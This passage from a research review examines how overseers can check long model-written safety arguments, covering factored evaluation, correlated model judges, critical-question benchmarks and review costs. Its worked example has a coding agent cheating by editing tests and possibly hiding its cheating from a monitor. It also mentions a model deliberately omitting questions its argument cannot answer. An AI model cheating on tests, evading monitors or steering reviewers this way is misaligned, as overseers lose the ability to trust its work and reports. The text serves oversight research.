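| A needed premise or step left out | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| A contradiction added | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| An invented detail added | 66.3% | 1.44 |

Omissions were the hardest errors to notice and the most common type in models' unedited explanations. This agrees with Ought's finding about missing evidence, in a very different task. Factored evaluation could make omissions even harder to notice, because a judge who sees only one step has little chance of noticing that another is missing. That judge also cannot notice a contradiction between two distant steps, which readers of the whole text catch fairly well.

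A judge needs to see at least the earlier claims that a step relies on. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to find errors in a long piece of model reasoning, and several could not trace its conclusions back to their premises. The researchers built a tool that links each step to its premises and flags possible errors. Sixteen people who tried it said in interviews that it was helpful, but interviews cannot establish whether it made their judgments more accurate. The tool finds the links with a language model, using a method that identified 90% of premises in earlier work. If a link were missing in factored evaluation, a judge would see a sound step without one of its premises and might reject it.

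A helpful display can also give people false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with more of the agent's process, and tested it with another 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the old display but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

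### When every step is sound

An argument can fail even if every step in it is sound. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) call this the local-global gap in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*. They count reasoning as locally sound if each substantive step follows from the evidence and earlier steps, and as globally sufficient if it addresses the question and establishes the model's answer.

In one example, the question was whether the director of *Please Give* or the director of *Moonstruck* was born first. Every step of the model's reasoning was correct, including that Norman Jewison, who directed *Moonstruck*, was born before Nicole Holofcener, who directed *Please Give*, but its final answer was *Please Give*.

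Human annotators examined 2,598 responses from three models and found 313 in which the reasoning was not globally sufficient. Every step was sound in 145 of these, nearly half. The answer contradicted the reasoning in 69 of those 145, the reasoning addressed a different question in 51, and the reasoning stopped too early in 25.

Automated tools that compare claims with the evidence caught at most 11% of the 145 when the researchers allowed them to flag no more than 5% of reliable responses. Under the same limit, a check of whether the reasoning addressed the question and a check of whether it established the answer each caught about 42%, without using the evidence. The two were good at different things, so an overseer would want both.

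The models in this study were fairly small and the questions had short factual answers, so the rates may not apply to safety arguments. A human reviewer would probably spot the wrong film title too, but reasoning that drifts to a different question is harder to notice. For example, twenty sound steps in a safety report could prove that an agent answers questions honestly, when the reviewer needed to know whether the agent would secretly work against its developers.

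Factored evaluation can fill part of this gap by having someone check the last step, from the subclaims to the final claim, as Ought did when it asked judges to assume that the subclaims were true. But the claim about the film banned in China failed at that step, and the judges missed it. Someone also has to compare the final claim with the question the overseer originally asked.

An argument can also be doubtful as a whole even though no single step looks wrong. If each of 20 independent steps is 97% likely to be right, every judge has good reason to pass their step, but the chance that all 20 are right is only 54%. Multiplying the judges' probabilities would reveal this, but the result depends heavily on how they use the scale. If they said 92% instead of 97%, the product would be 19%. Ought's judges often differed by far more than five points on the same step.

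In harder cases, an argument has a definite flaw that nobody can feasibly find. Researchers who study debate between AI systems call these obfuscated arguments. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write that a safety argument based on debate would need to assume, among other things, that none occur.

Even without any such trick, some steps are as hard to judge as the question they came from. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether a new agent is scheming. Experts could reasonably disagree about that, and a wrong answer could invalidate every assessment that relies on the experiment. Splitting up an argument still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues leave open how far this is true of alignment research.

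### When judges or steps share the same errors

The benefit of having three judges per step depended on their making different mistakes. Organisations will be tempted to use language models as judges because they are cheap, but models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

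effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. However many similar models Kohli added, it could never be worth more than about 2.6. Three such judges are worth about 1.7, so a majority of three would improve on a single judge by less than the earlier table suggests.

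Agreement among the nine models was also weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would have been. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while equally skilled independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. On this and two similar tasks, the model panels were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while comparable human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8. The comparison may favour people, because the answer given by most of 100 human annotators was counted as correct.

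*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss with ten other model judges, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Two versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore reduces the overlap in errors, but much of it remains.

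The steps can also share a weakness, which better judges would not fix. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that a new agent is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and no one notices. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the papers were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in ten million. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and each paper's conclusion fails without it, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%.

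Such dependencies can be hard to find, because a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. An overseer could ask an AI to pick a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to check, but she would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent write a few new papers that capture what the whole collection found, so that people have less to check. Neither method lets the overseer rely only on judging papers in isolation. A judge who sees one paper can assess whether its theory is true, but somebody has to read across all ten to notice that they depend on one another.

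## Critical questions written by language models

A judge who sees a single step of an argument still has to think of what might be wrong with it. Critical questions could help, but few overseers have heard of argument schemes, and a long document contains more inferences than anyone could match to schemes by hand. In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) collected 220 passages from real debates in which other researchers had already marked the schemes. The passages averaged about 140 words and 3.1 schemes. At that rate, a forty-page safety argument with 500 words per page would contain about 450 schemes, which means over 1,000 questions at two or three per scheme. The collection leaves out passages without arguments, so there would probably be fewer questions in practice, but still far too many for a reviewer with two days.

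People who know the schemes also find it difficult to match arguments to them. In an earlier study, *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024), two annotators tried to fill in scheme templates for 60 arguments. They gave up on nine because they could not see how the text fitted the scheme that earlier annotators had assigned to it.

A language model can write questions about every paragraph of a report in minutes. Most research so far has measured whether people consider these questions good. There is much less evidence about whether they lead anyone to a correct verdict.

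### The task and its scoring

In the 2025 benchmark, a model reads a passage and writes three critical questions about it. The passages come from the American presidential debates of 2016, Reddit, the BBC radio programme *Moral Maze* and an online discussion of airline policies. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled 4,976 questions about these passages, some made from scheme templates and others written by a language model. They used three labels:

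- A question is useful if its answer could challenge one of the arguments in the passage.
- It is unhelpful if it is a valid question but unlikely to challenge any of them.
- It is invalid if it cannot challenge them, for example because it misreads the speaker, introduces a new topic or would suit any text.

In one passage, a speaker says money did not flow into industry in the developed world because industry there was not making enough. Asking whether anything else could explain this is useful. Asking how the speaker defines "the developed world" is unhelpful, and asking whether the argument supports socialist policies is invalid. A model that wrote these three questions would score one third, because only useful questions earn points.

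Overall, the annotators called 61% of the questions useful, 23% unhelpful and 16% invalid. These labels are partly a matter of opinion. After three rounds of work on the guidelines, two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

To score a new question automatically, a program finds the most similar labelled question about the same passage and copies its label. A question unlike any labelled one gets no label, so somebody has to judge it by hand or count it as a failure. Automatic scoring can therefore penalise a model for an original question, which is sometimes the kind a reviewer most needs.

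### How well models did

Calvo Figueras and Agerri tested 11 models. The models' average scores across three automatic scoring methods ranged from 42% to 57%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest. The 34 test passages were probably harder than most, because the researchers picked those with the most even mix of labels. Only 43% of the original labelled questions about these passages were useful, compared with 67% for the other passages.

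Many of the models' questions were formulaic. Half of those from two Qwen models followed one of two templates, such as asking what evidence a speaker provides for some claim. Claude relied on a similar template but chose better claims to put into it. The choice of claim matters a lot. If a reviewer asked what evidence supports the claim that a new model reasons better, its developers could point to the benchmark scores, and the reviewer would not find out whether the benchmark's answers had leaked.

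Thirteen teams then competed on the same test passages in a shared task, an open contest among research groups. Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*, report top scores of 67.6%, 62.7% and 59.8%, against 52.9% for the better of two simple baselines. Each team wrote three questions for each of 34 passages. The winner wrote 69 useful questions out of 102 and the runner-up 64, so their order could easily be due to chance.

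*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning method. One model writes eight candidate questions, four with the passage's schemes in the prompt and four without, and a second model picks the best three. The winning entry used GPT-4o for both jobs, although the abstract presents the method as a success for small open models. On automatic scoring, the winning entry got 50.0% and the version with small models got 36.3%. The winner trailed the eventual runner-up at that stage and moved ahead only after people labelled the questions that automatic scoring could not match.

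These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. HiTZ, the research centre behind the benchmark, runs the *Critical Questions Generation Leaderboard*, which accepts results from newer systems.

*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, February 2026) comes closer to an overseer's work because it used whole research papers. Four experts scored questions about conference submissions without knowing who or what had written each question. A question earned one point each for requiring real thought, drawing on specific evidence in the paper and being about that paper in particular. Human reviewers' questions averaged 1.57 out of 3, compared with 0.80 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap was widest for evidence, with 46% of the human questions earning the point and only 12% of o3's. Both models date from 2025, so the gap may be smaller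 now. But the safety reviewer would do well to write some questions herself, especially about the parts of the argument she understands best.

### What templates and models each leave out

The 2024 study compared questions from scheme templates with questions that the language models Llama 2 and Zephyr wrote about the same 21 passages. The models produced 495 questions, of which only 28% were both relevant to the passage and capable of weakening one of its annotated arguments. Many of the rest brought in new topics or criticised views that the speaker did not hold. Adding a definition of critical questions to the prompt lowered the share of relevant questions from 81% to 71% for Llama 2 and from 68% to 29% for Zephyr, which began to write questions that would suit any argument.

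The researchers then sorted the valid questions by what they asked about.

| What the question asks about | From templates (129) | From models (207) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 24% | 27% |
| Relation between premises and conclusion | 27% | 21% |
| Consequences | 11% | 17% |
| Definitions of terms | 0% | 16% |
| Exceptions | 18% | 3% |
| Sources | 11% | 3% |
| Alternatives | 5% | 3% |
| Other | 5% | 10% |

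None of the template questions was about what a term meant. That is a serious omission for a safety argument, where "honest" might mean only that an agent stated no falsehood in its final message. The models wrote few questions about sources, exceptions or alternatives. A question about leaked benchmark answers would probably fall under exceptions or alternatives, which together made up 22% of the template questions and 7% of the models' questions.

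Only a quarter of the models' valid questions had a counterpart among the template questions, so a reviewer who used both would have a wider range of questions. The percentages for models are rough, because a question that applied to several arguments was counted once for each. Newer models may also produce different kinds of question. Still, the comparison is a good reason to check which kinds a model tends to leave out before relying on it.

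### Does it help to give the model the templates?

Putting the scheme's standard questions in the prompt, a simple remedy to try if models seldom ask about exceptions, has had mixed results. Favero and colleagues tried four arrangements with small models on 79 passages.

| Schemes in the prompt | Useful questions among the three selected |
|---|---|
| None | 57.7% |
| All the passage's schemes in one prompt | 56.5% |
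| A separate prompt for each scheme | 51.6% |
| Candidates with and without schemes, pooled | 62.4% |

Templates alone did not help, but pooling the two kinds of question apparently did. The gain may be smaller than it looks, since what appears to be the same pooled setup scored only 57.2% on the full set of development passages, and that set has no score without schemes for comparison.

Another team, Kanadan, Kiesel and colleagues (2025, *Webis at CQs-Gen 2025*), scored 0.72 on the development passages both with and without templates. They found the template-based questions rigid and left the templates out of their final entry. The ranking of teams is weak evidence about the value of schemes. Calvo Figueras and colleagues point out that three of the four best teams said schemes had helped them, but those three were also the only teams in the top four that used GPT-4o or its smaller version,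 and several teams found that the choice of model mattered more than the prompt.

All the teams also worked from passages in which people had already marked the schemes. An overseer with a new safety report would lack this advantage, because a model would have to identify the schemes first.

These scores depend on the number of useful questions, not on whether the questions cover the important weaknesses. Three useful questions about evidence score the same as one each about evidence, sources and exceptions. Templates could therefore be more useful to a reviewer than the scores suggest, because they make it more likely that somebody asks the neglected kinds of question.

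### From a question to a verdict

A question counts as useful if its answer could challenge the argument, and such questions can often be asked about sound arguments too. For example, it is sensible to ask whether something else could explain a higher test score, even when nothing else does. The benchmark's labels do not record which arguments were unsound.

Suppose a safety report contains 100 inferences, five of which are flawed, and a model writes three questions about each. If 68% of the questions are useful whether or not the inference is flawed, the reviewer will have about 200 useful questions, only about 10 of which concern a flawed inference. She has to answer the questions to find out which 10. If she instead treats each question as evidence against the report, she will doubt the whole report more without learning which inferences are flawed.

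Models are not yet good at picking the useful questions from such a list. Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2025), in *TriLLaMA at CQs-Gen 2025*, had a Llama model write ten questions per passage and other Llama models select the useful ones. The selecting models classified 75% to 85% of the questions as useful, compared with 44% in the official labels. Another 18% had no official label, but even if all of those were useful, the models would still have selected too many. Having two models debate which questions to keep did not improve the selection. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked models to label questions directly, agreement with the human labels never exceeded a kappa of 0.1.

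Sharma and colleagues found something similar with newer models and research papers. GPT-5 matched the experts' yes-or-no scores 53% of the time, about the same as a coin toss, and GPT-4.1 matched them only 32% of the time. Most of the model-written questions had earned no points from the experts, so GPT-4.1's mistakes were probably mostly cases of giving credit to questions that did not deserve it. Sharma and colleagues also trained a model on the experts' scores, and it matched them 72% of the time, so training can reduce the problem.

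Writing enough good questions seems easier than choosing among them. In one test by Favero and colleagues, 55.9% of the questions were useful when three out of eight were picked at random, and 59.3% when a model picked them. A perfect selector would have reached 93.5%, so the lists nearly always contained enough useful questions, but the model's choices were only slightly better than random selection. A person who knows the subject might choose better, although the annotators' moderate agreement suggests that people would often disagree about which questions are useful.

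#### Judging the answers

Somebody then has to answer each question and decide whether the answer is good enough. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) automated the whole exchange with recent models. Nine models gave verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scheme of each model's argument and reworded the scheme's standard questions to fit the case. The model that had given the verdict then answered the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored its defence.

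The defences failed at least one criterion 18.2% of the time, nearly always because the reasons were insufficient for the conclusion. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the disagreements. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two judges who each failed 18% of defences at random would agree about 70% of the time.

The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study cannot show whether unsound arguments failed more often than sound ones. The scoring is also worrying, because defences rated weak contained more words like "might" and more expressions of doubt, and outright contradiction or retreat was rare. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores show when a model has narrowed its claim but not whether it was right to do so. A developer's model that admitted, under questioning, that its tests might not resemble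 real use could therefore score worse than one that insisted they did.

*TRACE* (2026), a proposed method for auditing the decisions of AI agents, gives critical questions a more modest role. It uses them as a low-effort first screen and leaves more formal tests to settle whether the argument holds. The evidence supports this approach better than it supports treating a well-defended argument as sound.

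#### Finding planted errors

To test whether a model can detect flaws, researchers need material whose flaws they already know. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) describes REFLECT, a benchmark built from the work of research agents, which are AI systems that search for information over many steps and write reports with sources. Its creators took records of this work, used a language model to plant one error in each, and had two annotators check the result. They planted 140 errors in the agents' reasoning, 132 in their use of tools such as search engines, and 200 in the final reports.

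Fourteen models then scored the original and the altered version separately. A model succeeded if it scored the original higher. The table shows five of the models, including the best in each column.

| Judge | Reasoning errors | Tool-use errors | Report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
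| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

Equal scores counted as failures, so these figures do not mean that the judges did worse than guessing. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the reasoning errors, almost certainly because it gave both versions of nearly every record the same score. Still, an overseer who relied on such scores would have missed about half the errors, even with the best judge for each type.

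Judges did better when they scored individual steps instead of the whole record. On reasoning errors, GPT-5.4 rose from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%. This supports dividing up a long argument, at least for model judges. However, they were better at noticing some problems, such as drifting off topic, when they saw the whole record. The test compares two versions of the same work, so it does not show how often a judge would wrongly flag a sound step that it saw alone.

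None of these judges used critical questions. Repeating the test with judges who are given the questions for each step would show whether the questions help models find errors. The same planted errors could also be used in a trial with people.

### When the questioner resembles the author

The easiest way to get critical questions about a model's argument is to ask the same model for them. But if the model overlooked the possibility of leaked answers when it wrote the argument, it may well overlook it again when it writes the questions. The reviewer would then see a long list of hard questions, all with good answers, and feel more confident than if she had seen no questions. A model could also deliberately leave out a question that its argument can't answer well, so that the argument is accepted.

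A different model trained on similar data may have the same gaps. In Kohli's study, nine models classifying sentences were worth only about two independent votes. The overlap between models could be larger or smaller when they look for weaknesses in an argument instead.

Training a model to write arguments that survive a particular questioner could make the problem worse, for the same reason that training on human ratings does.

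The nearest evidence on a model questioning itself is mildly reassuring. In the study of moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions, helped to score the answers and was one of the nine models tested. Its own defences failed 54.8% of the time, the worst result of the nine, and GPT-5.4 marked them as failing for insufficient reasons about as often as Claude did. So Claude did not score its own answers leniently. But this is little evidence about blind spots in the questions, because a question that Claude never thought of would not appear in the results. Claude also had to work from each scheme's standard list, which left it less room to omit questions.

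A standard list of questions may offer some protection because it does not depend on the model, so a reviewer can check that each question has been asked. However, the model still chooses the scheme and could choose the wrong one.

Another protection is to take the questions from an independent model. The REFLECT results give some support for this, because the judges had clearly different strengths. GPT-OSS-120B was the best at finding reasoning errors and mediocre on tool use, while Claude Opus 4.7 was nearly the reverse. But the differences did not follow company lines. GPT-5.3-Codex had results similar to those of Claude Opus 4.7 and very different from those of GPT-OSS-120B, which also comes from OpenAI. An overseer should therefore test possible questioners on planted errors of the relevant kind, not just pick another company's model.

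How much a second model adds depends on how many errors it catches that the first one misses. GPT-OSS-120B caught 45.7% of the reasoning errors and GPT-5.4 caught 37.1%. If their successes were independent, at least one of them would catch about 66%. If GPT-5.4 caught only errors that GPT-OSS-120B also caught, the pair would still catch only 45.7%. The pair's actual rate can't be calculated from the published totals, and the second model would also add false alarms.

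The questioner could also be an adversary whose explicit job is to find a fault. But the experiments by Elasky and colleagues suggest that an adversary that knows no more than the reviewer may add little except more objections. The unsuccessful debates in the shared task also suggest this, though they failed partly because of their design. The Llama models tried to discuss all ten questions at once and sometimes lost track of the debate.

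Researchers could directly test whether a model's critical questions miss the errors in its own arguments. They would give reviewers arguments written by one model, some with known errors, along with questions from the same model, a different model or the standard lists. They would count how often each set of questions led reviewers to the real error and how often it led them to reject an argument that had none.

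## A review procedure with critical questions at each step

The aids described so far each cover one part of a review, but they can be combined into a proposed procedure for checking a long piece of model reasoning. Someone divides the text into claims and inferences, names the scheme of each inference and chooses critical questions for it. A person then answers the questions from evidence, and a rule combines the answers into a verdict. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the whole procedure with human reviewers, so it is unknown whether it helps them tell good arguments from bad ones.

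The middle steps of the procedure are familiar. Hoffmann and Catrambone (2023), in *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments*, describe a three-step version: find the scheme, try to answer its questions, and judge the argument by how many have satisfactory answers. Like other critics, they doubt that any list of schemes can be complete or that readers can easily pick the right one. In their study of moral dilemmas, Henselmans and colleagues came closest to carrying out the whole procedure, but models did nearly all the work.

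### The five stages

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the text | The full document | A numbered list of claims, showing which support which | Unstated premises are not on the list |
| Name the scheme | One inference | A scheme, or "none fits" | The wrong scheme brings the wrong questions |
| Choose questions | The inference and its scheme | About five questions | The question that matters is missing |
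| Answer them | The questions and the underlying evidence | A good answer, a fault or "unknown", each with its source | A fluent reply passes for evidence |
| Combine the answers | All the answers and the list of claims | Accept, reject, or ask for specific evidence | Many good answers hide one fatal fault |

A model can do much of the first stage. *Critical Inker* (2026) describes a writing tool that has a model quote every claim and premise in an essay. Models often misquote, so the software looks for the closest matching passage. The tool also separates independent reasons, which support a claim on their own, from joined reasons, which support it only in combination. This distinction matters in the last stage because the inference fails if one of two joined reasons fails, but if one of two independent reasons fails, the other may still be enough. The weakest-link rule from Ought's experiment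 would reject the argument in both cases.

A list of quotations can't include a premise that the author never wrote down, and Ought's judges often overlooked missing evidence. To find such gaps, a judge can start from the conclusion and work out what any argument for it would have to cover. Hoffmann and Catrambone use the example of Nicholas Stern's claim that the benefits of early action on climate change far outweigh the costs of not acting. An argument for this claim has to cover both acting and not acting. If either is missing, anyone who understands the conclusion can see the gap, whatever they think about climate policy.

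In the second stage, a reviewer may question a different argument from the one the model relied on. Henselmans and colleagues compared the schemes in models' reasoning before a verdict with those in their justifications afterwards. For the eight models whose reasoning, or a summary of it, was readable, the schemes differed in 20% to 42% of dilemmas. One model assigned all the schemes, so some of the differences may be labelling errors. But if a company has both the original reasoning and the polished report, it makes sense to divide up both.

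For the third stage, a reviewer could use two or three standard questions from the scheme and one from an independent model, and always ask which unstated assumptions the inference depends on. Favero and colleagues told the model that selected their questions to drop redundant ones, which is a good rule for people too, since every question takes time to answer.

The fourth stage needs a person who has access to logs and data and is free to answer "unknown". In the fifth stage, the reviewer shouldn't just count good answers, as the three-step version suggests, because one fatal fault makes an argument bad even if it has 19 good answers.

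### The nearest published design

*TRACE*, from July 2026, comes closest to fully specifying this procedure. It defines a standard record for each piece of reasoning an AI agent acts on, with fields for the claim, its premises and unstated assumptions, the scheme, the evidence, the objections, whatever is missing, and a verdict. Software can add corrections but cannot overwrite earlier entries, so an auditor can see what the agent relied on at the time.

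Each part of the argument also gets one of five labels: stated in the text, supplied by the author when asked, reconstructed by the evaluator, absent, or contradicted by the author's own statements. The record includes the weighted share of essential parts that the evaluator had to reconstruct. This helps an overseer because a generous reader can turn a bad argument into a good one without noticing how much she has added.

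The reviewer also records coverage, which is the number of critical questions answered divided by the number that apply. If four of five are answered, coverage is 0.8. Answering a minor question raises coverage as much as answering the decisive one, and someone has to judge what counts as an answer. Coverage therefore does not measure quality, though it is easy to misread it that way.

*TRACE* therefore uses the questions only for screening and leaves the final judgment to a more formal test, if one exists. In the main example, someone argues that schools should fund music programmes to raise maths scores, because pupils who take music lessons score higher. The critical questions raise the possibility that family income explains both the lessons and the scores. A causal analysis then shows that the data cannot establish an effect of the lessons. The record lists the correlation as provisionally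 accepted, the causal claim as deferred until someone runs a suitable experiment, and the policy conclusion as rejected in its current form.

For most schemes, however, no formal test exists, and the answer to the critical question is the final judgment. This is probably true of many inferences in a safety argument, such as the inference that artificial tests are typical of real use. The separation gives little protection in these cases.

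Other rules in the design would be easy to adopt. Certain faults, such as premises accepted without audited evidence, block acceptance however high the other scores are. An incomplete record never counts as acceptance. The verdict on an argument is also separate from the decision about how to use it, so a company could rely on an argument for an internal trial and still refuse to release a product based on it.

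None of this has experimental support yet. The music example is an illustration, and a second example, about a flood rescue, uses invented numbers. *TRACE* specifies a benchmark, a series of comparisons that each leave out one component, and a study of two otherwise identical agents with and without the records, but it reports no results. It names in advance some results that would count against the design, such as finding that a single model call that fills in the whole record does as well as the staged procedure with similar resources.

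### A worked example

Suppose that developers have retrained a coding agent to stop it cheating, for instance by editing the tests its code has to pass. A model writes this invented argument about the result:

1. In 400 tasks, a monitoring program flagged cheating in 60 of the old agent's runs and 12 of the new agent's.
2. In an earlier check, the monitor flagged 90 of 100 runs in which people had found cheating.
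3. So the new agent cheats less on these tasks.
4. The new agent's runs take 60% less time, so it will cost less to use.
5. The agents differ only in the retraining, so the retraining caused the fall in cheating.
6. So the new agent is less willing to cheat, and the company should release it.

Step 3 is an argument from sign, with the monitor's flags as the sign of cheating. One of its critical questions is how strongly the sign correlates with what it is supposed to indicate. The reviewer looks up the earlier check and finds that all 100 runs came from the old agent. The missing premise is therefore that the monitor is also good at catching the new agent's cheating. That may be false, because the retraining could have taught the agent to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

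She can calculate how much this matters. If the monitor catches 90% of the old agent's cheating and raises no false alarms, the old agent cheated in about 67 runs. If it catches only 18% of the new agent's cheating, then with 12 flags the new agent also cheated in about 67 runs, which is no improvement.

She asks colleagues to read a random 100 of the new agent's 388 unflagged runs, and they find cheating in one. That suggests about 16 cheating runs in total, and probably no more than about 33 even if the sample was unlucky. The premise was missing but the conclusion was right, so step 3 stands.

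The other steps also seem fine. Shorter runs cost less. Both agents had the same tasks and tools, so the retraining probably caused the fall in cheating. For step 6, the reviewer asks whether anything other than a reduced willingness to cheat could explain the fall. If she judges this step in isolation, she sees only steps 3 and 5. The only alternative she knows of is hidden cheating, which her colleagues have just found unlikely, so she passes the step.

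Step 4 contains the clue she needs, although its only role in the argument is to support a claim about cost. Agents often cheat when they are stuck. An agent that gives up sooner would cheat less and finish faster, but it might be just as willing to cheat when told to keep going. This flaw belongs under "other explanations" in the list of questions, but she won't connect the two facts if she answers each question from one step alone.

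Comparing rival explanations, as in ACH, does bring them together, because every piece of evidence goes into the same table.

| Evidence | Less willing to cheat | Hides its cheating | Gives up sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags fell from 60 to 12 | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| People found one cheat in 100 unflagged runs | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Runs take 60% less time | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |

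An agent that stops cheating has to do more of the work honestly, so its runs should take longer. "Gives up sooner" is the only explanation with nothing against it. The count doesn't prove this explanation, since the retraining may also have made the agent more efficient. But it gives the reviewer two things to check next: how many tasks each agent abandoned, and how often each one cheats when it isn't allowed to stop. If the new agent cheats as often as the old one when neither is allowed to stop, step 6 is false even though the first five steps are true.

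Someone still has to think of the third column, though the table makes that more likely by prompting the reviewer to consider what would explain all the evidence. The table helps less when pieces of evidence share a hidden assumption. For that problem, Bowkis and colleagues mention the Bayesian belief network, a diagram used in safety engineering to show how uncertainties depend on one another. The reviewer can only draw the dependencies she has noticed.

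### What a review would cost

A long report might contain 200 inferences. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each of five questions per inference would need eight hours and 20 minutes, before combining any answers. That just about fits into two days, but the 30 seconds is a guess, and experiments with real reviewers suggest very different figures.

| Basis for the estimate | Time per step | Time for 200 steps |
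|---|---|---|
| Students checking school mathematics | 9 to 15 seconds | 30 to 50 minutes |
| Five questions at 30 seconds each | 2.5 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Experts checking competition proofs | 16 minutes | 54 hours |

The first row comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose students took about a minute to check a solution of four to seven steps. The last row comes from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which mathematical experts graded 1,860 steps in 200 model-written proofs. The grading took over 500 hours, including a first marking and three rounds of review. A single marking might take about a quarter of that time, which works out to about 13 hours per 200 steps. A safety argument is probably closer to these proofs than to school mathematics, and it also lacks the official solutions that these experts could consult.

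#### Sampling

A reviewer could check 40 of the 200 inferences, chosen at random, in 100 minutes. If five inferences are flawed, there is a 68% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. But if the argument has a single fatal flaw, the chance of including it is only 20%, and she may not notice it even if it is included. A sample with no flawed inferences isn't very reassuring, since it would occur about 6% of the time even if 12 of the 200 were flawed.

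Sampling is therefore better for estimating how careful a model's work generally is than for deciding whether to accept one argument. The sample also has to be random. Pandit and colleagues found that models usually start a proof correctly and go wrong after a few steps, so a reviewer who reads only the opening pages may miss the errors.

#### Checking what the conclusion depends on

If the conclusion depends on only 40 of the inferences, checking those also takes 100 minutes, which seems a much better use of the time when deciding about one argument. The reviewer works backwards from the conclusion and gives priority to joined reasons, because a flaw in any one of them can make the inference fail.

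The risk is that the list of dependencies is wrong. In the worked example, the conclusion did not formally depend on step 4, so a reviewer using this method would have skipped the run times. She can reduce the risk by skimming the rest of the report for facts to add to the table of rival explanations, without asking five questions about each inference.

#### Machine screening

A model could check every inference and pass the doubtful ones to a person. The best recent test of this is *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), which planted 357 errors in 30 research papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tried twelve reviewing systems on them. The errors ranged from typos and flipped signs to abstracts that contradicted the paper.

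The study also provides evidence on whether written procedures help models. Each of three models reviewed the papers once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of instructions. The table shows the share of planted errors the models found in the astrophysics papers.

| Model | One-sentence request | Long instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
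| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

The instructions made a large difference to the model that did worst without them and almost none to the one that did best. This pattern is suggestive, although the instructions were not critical questions. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the long instructions found 81.1%. On astrophysics, the best result was 70.6%, from a system that combined several models with computer algebra, code and retrieval of the cited papers.

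For most systems, fewer than 10% of detections on clean copies were false positives. That figure appears to be a share of the problems the systems raised, so it doesn't measure how often they would flag a sound inference. A reviewer needs that rate to plan her time.

Results vary greatly with the kind of error. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that the tool found 89.7% of 29 real errors in equations and proofs from retracted papers, while a single call to a model found just over half. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best of several systems found only 27% of errors planted in the findings, results or conclusions of 115 papers. Those systems ran on weaker models, which may explain much of the gap. Some of the systems also recorded an error in their working notes but left it out of the final review, so a person should see the notes as well.

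A poor screen can be worse than none if people trust it. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker models passed almost every step. The scores they report for GPT-4.1 imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught only 14% of the incorrect ones. Stronger models did far better, but a company should still test its own screen on the kind of argument it reviews.

The three methods work best together. A person could check the 40 inferences that matter most, then up to 20 others that a model has flagged, then a random 20 that it has passed. That is at most 80 inferences, or three hours and 20 minutes at the original pace. The random 20 give a rough idea of what the model misses, though they are too few for a precise estimate on any single report.

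### When answering becomes a routine

The procedure is supposed to replace heuristic judgment, but people could end up applying heuristic judgment to the procedure itself. Suppose that five of the 200 inferences are flawed and that one question exposes each flaw. A reviewer who answers all 1,000 questions in eight hours and 20 minutes will reach a question that exposes a flaw about once every 100 minutes. Her other 995 answers will all amount to "fine". Her attention would very likely drift, and a colleague who sees a complete form may take it as proof of a careful review. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people who answered two prompts about an AI's plan found this more helpful than answering one, but they didn't judge the output significantly better.

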